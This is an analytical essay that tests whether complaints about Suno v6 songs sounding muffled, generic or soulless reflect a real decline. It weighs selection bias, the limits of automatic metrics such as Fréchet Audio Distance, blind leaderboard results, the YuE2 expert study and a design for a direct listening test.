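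Suppose a user tried 20 wordings of a prompt on v4.5 and kept the best one. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If a wording's success on v4.5 has a correlation of 0.5 with its success on v6, the same prompt will be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average on v6. The user would hear a clear drop even if the two models were equally good. The Dutch music site Digimuziek warned of this within a week of the launch, in an article with a headline saying that readers would have to learn prompting again.

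Users also tend to compare new songs with old favourites. Suppose a subscriber would score both models' songs at 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If they made 500 songs with v4.5 and saved the best ten, the saved songs would average about 84. Their first four songs from v6 would average 60, and the best of the four would score about 70. Online posts exaggerate the effect because satisfied users post less.

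If this is the whole explanation, the complaints should fade as people learn to use v6, and strangers judging songs from fresh prompts should hear no decline.

### The same complaints about earlier models

Critics used much the same words before Suno changed its training data. In his 2025 Verge review of v5, *Suno’s upgraded AI music generator is technically impressive, but still soulless*, O'Brien called the vocals "painfully generic". He asked for an unaccompanied voice without reverb or harmonies, but both songs had them. When he asked for krautrock from the late 1970s, v4.5+ came close except for the singing, while v5 often drifted towards 1980s synth-pop. But he found v5's mixes much cleaner and its arrangements more complex.

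"Muffled" has a similar history. In *Suno v5 vs v5.5*, a comparison for the maker of a music-mastering tool, Korhonen (2026) called v5's version of a thrash metal track "muffled" and much preferred v5.5's. Whittaker, in *How has Suno V5.5 Update Gone For You?*, also thought v5.5 was an improvement but complained that its singers could lose character between sections and that it still misread strong prompts.

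The licensed data cannot have caused any of these faults, so the same complaints in September are weak evidence against that data. They are still some evidence of a decline. Suppose such complaints have a 90 percent chance of appearing after a release that is worse, and a 60 percent chance after one that isn't. Someone who put the chance of a decline at 50 percent should then raise it to 60 percent on hearing them.

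The earlier critics may also have been right. O'Brien's examples are specific, and several describe a model that had become more polished and less likely to sound odd. If Suno's models have changed in this way with each release, that would explain why people keep making the same complaint.

### Measuring muffled, generic and soulless songs

Korhonen's measurements show how software can test for muffling. On the metal track, v5's sound was 10 to 15 decibels weaker than v5.5's between 2 and 14 kHz, or between a tenth and a thirtieth of the power. The range from 6 to 14 kHz contained 3.48 percent of the energy in v5's version and 12.45 percent in v5.5's.

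For a piano ballad in the same comparison, the figure instead fell from 2.31 percent in v5 to 1.05 percent in v5.5, but Korhonen again preferred v5.5 because v5 had filled the upper range with hiss. The figure alone therefore can't show whether the upper range contains cymbals or noise. A fair test would compare many songs within each genre and have people listen to them at matched loudness, since a louder recording often seems clearer and fuller. Korhonen made four songs per model for each of five prompts and analysed the closest-matching pair for each prompt. This made the arrangements more comparable, but five chosen pairs cannot show how often either model produces a muffled song.

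Measuring "generic", in the sense of songs that resemble one another, takes many songs from one prompt. A neural network converts each song into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher calculates how similar the embeddings are. For n songs with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, a simple measure of diversity is:

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of songs

Twenty songs give 190 pairs to compare. The researcher would repeat this for many prompts on each model, with v6's Variety slider at zero so that every song came from the same wording. The network's scores may depend more on the singer's tone than on the melody, so people should check that songs it scores as similar sound similar. Broken songs also raise the diversity score without giving anyone a better idea, so v6-wild could score well partly because its songs are broken in many different ways.

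Only listeners can judge whether singing is soulless. AI models are a poor substitute even for rating overall quality. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) compared five AI models' scores with human ratings of generated music and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31. A better test would have several people hear the same lyrics sung by both Suno models and say which performance moved them more. If they disagreed widely, calling the singing "soulless" might reflect the listener's taste more than the model.

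### Fréchet Audio Distance

Researchers often score music generators with the Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, which compares a collection of generated music with a collection of real music. They calculate embeddings for both, then the average μ and the covariance Σ of each collection. Σ describes how the embeddings spread around their average. With r for real music and g for generated music:

FAD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

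A lower score means the two collections are more alike. The first term measures the distance between their averages, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation of each collection.

FAD can fail to detect what subscribers complained about. If real music has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature, a model with the right average but half the spread has a FAD of 0.25. Its songs are typical but have too little variety. A model that makes varied but slightly unusual songs, with the right spread and an average that is off by 0.5, gets the same score. The score also depends on which real music is used for comparison. If it is a collection of mainstream pop, a model could improve its score by losing rare styles.

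Human ratings can move in the opposite direction from Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), an automatic measure of audio quality. In the MusicGen experiments, FAD worsened from 3.1 to 3.4 to 3.8 as the model grew, but listeners rated the larger versions' sound more highly.

### Blind rankings since September

The largest known blind test of v6 comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, its evaluators hear two songs made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose one after listening to at least 10 seconds of each. The company matches the songs' loudness but leaves their tone alone, so a muffled song stays muffled. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes and converts the results to Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above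 another should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In early November, v6 led *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' ranking for songs with singing, with 1144 points from 3,037 samples. The free v6-mini was second with 1132 points from 3,151 samples. A 12-point gap means evaluators would choose the paid v6 over the free model only about 52 percent of the time.

A Chinese model, ACE Music v1, then took first place with 1160 points, as DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* reported on 18 November. That lead also corresponds to being chosen over the runner-up only about 52 percent of the time, and v6 was still first for instrumental music, with 1148 points.

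The vocal ranking lists no older Suno model, but rivals that appear in both this ranking and its predecessor allow a rough comparison. The older figures come from rgb.ir's *Best AI for generating music*, a buyer's guide that copied them:

| Rival | v5.5's lead in the older ranking | v6's lead in the newer ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | 9 points | 81 points |
| Eleven Music v2 | 102 points | 142 points |

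Suno's expected share of wins against Mureka V9 rose from about 51 percent with v5.5 to about 61 percent with v6. This suggests that v6 is better, but between the two rankings Artificial Analysis changed its method and replaced public voters with evaluators it had vetted. More consistent voters could have widened every gap, although the gap between Suno's two rivals shrank from 93 points to 61. It is harder to rule out that the vetted evaluators have different tastes from the public.

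Even before v6 arrived, voters on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* did not share the fondness for v4.5. A September copy listed v5.5 at 1171 points and v4.5 at 1065, which implies that voters would choose v5.5 about 65 percent of the time. v4.5's score was based on 965 samples. The leaderboard covers only music without singing, and a minority of 35 percent would still include many subscribers.

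*Music Arena* (2025) introduced a different kind of test, in which people type their own prompts and vote between songs from two systems. This is closer to how subscribers use Suno. In slides about the project, its developers warned that controlled listening tests differ from enjoying music in everyday life. There is no known Music Arena result for v6.

Reviewers' comparisons have been much smaller. *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), presented three pairs of songs by v6 and ACE Music v1, in math rock, K-pop and roots reggae, before revealing which model made each song. The reviewer thought ACE's singing was more natural and that v6's voices seemed to float behind an electronic layer. This resembles the subscribers' complaints, but it is one person's opinion of three pairs, and the test compared v6 with a rival rather than with earlier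 Suno models.

### Experts' preferences in the YuE2 study

The best evidence about the older models comes from a study by a competitor. *YuE2* (2026) introduced a song generator whose developers include people from ACE Studio, which belongs to the company behind ACE Music. The developers recruited 62 paid listeners with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research, hid the models' names and randomised the order of the songs. Listeners had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song and pass hidden consistency checks. They made 2,545 judgements comparing YuE2 with six commercial systems, using 192 real user requests.

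Five of the six systems were Suno models, so YuE2 serves as a common opponent. The developers generated eight YuE2 songs for each request and entered the one that automatic scores ranked highest. The table shows the experts' overall preferences, with ties left out, beside three automatic quality scores for the Suno models:

| Suno model | Experts preferring Suno | Experts preferring YuE2 | SongBench | SongEval | AudioBox |
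|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 30.5% | 57.3% | 6.70 | 4.37 | 8.25 |
| v5 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 6.87 | 4.36 | 8.17 |
| v6 | 59.3% | 31.6% | 6.56 | 4.31 | 8.13 |

The experts liked v6 best of the three and v4.5 least, but v6 came last on all three automatic scores. Someone who had only those scores could have reported a decline that the listeners did not hear. The automatic results for v5.5 are also inconsistent, since it is ahead of v6 on SongBench and AudioBox but behind it on SongEval.

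The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate what a direct comparison of the Suno models might have found. If ties are split equally, v6's odds against YuE2 are about 1.77 to 1, v5's are 0.99 to 1 and v4.5's are 0.58 to 1. The ratios of these odds imply that experts would choose v6 over v5 about 64 percent of the time, and over v4.5 about 75 percent of the time. This assumes that all the models can be rated on one scale of quality, which is doubtful if a listener likes v4.5 for its odd melodies and v6 for its sound.

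The study is also evidence against muffling as a general fault in v6. On audio quality alone, the experts preferred the selected YuE2 songs to those of five commercial systems, and v6 was the exception. This result is more believable because ACE Studio, which was involved in the study, had no commercial reason to favor v6.

Subscribers could still object that few of them resemble the people in the study. The study used ordinary requests that nobody had refined for v4.5, and about half were in Chinese. The experts heard v5.5 but never compared it directly with v6.

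### Designing a direct test

A direct test would play listeners two songs made from the same prompt, one by an older model and one by v6, in random order and at the same loudness, and ask which they prefer. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) used a similar test to compare a music generator before and after tuning, with 40 prompts, and checked whether listeners' choices differed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

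Suppose 60 of 100 independent judgements favour the old model. If listeners had no real preference, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be:

p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.057

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements from 100. The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more vote for the old model would lower it to about 0.035, though the evidence would be almost the same. The range of plausible preferences is more useful to report, and for 60 votes it runs from about 50 to 70 percent.

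A hundred judgements is also too few to find a modest decline reliably. To have an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05, researchers would need roughly these numbers:

| True share preferring the old model | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 50 |

The judgements must be independent. If ten people judge each of ten song pairs, one bad v6 song can lose all ten votes on its pair. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same pair, the 100 votes carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Using 100 pairs, each judged by a different person, would be better.

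Listeners should answer separate questions about sound and composition, because the Product Hunt tester thought v6 was better at one and worse at the other. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (Silveira, Morais et al., 2026) supports this separation. Its analysis of 284 questions from music-generation research found six stable groups: rhythm, melody, audio, composition, structure and lyrics. Listeners could test for sameness by hearing four songs from each model for one prompt, then saying which set was more varied and which contained the song they would most like to keep.

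The main difficulty is that researchers outside Suno can represent the old models only with songs that people made before September. If subscribers send in their favourites, the old models will win even if they were no better, because people picked those songs from many attempts, while the new songs would be first attempts. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns about this kind of selection and recommends reporting how the researchers chose the prompts and how many songs each system made.

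Complete archives reduce selection bias. A subscriber could supply every song they made in, say, June 2026, including those they never replayed, and researchers would draw from these at random. They would then make the same number of v6 songs from the same prompts and sample them the same way. Researchers should exclude subscribers who routinely deleted bad songs, because their archives are already selections. Nobody should judge their own songs, since they would recognise the old ones.

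The old prompts would favour the old model if subscribers had refined them on it. Researchers could use the first wording of each prompt instead of the last, if the archive held both. They could also run the comparison twice, first with the old prompts unchanged and then after experienced users had refined them for v6 over as many attempts as they had made on the old model. If the old model won only the first time, subscribers had lost their skill with a familiar tool. If it won both times, v6 would be worse for the music those subscribers make, regardless of its general ranking.
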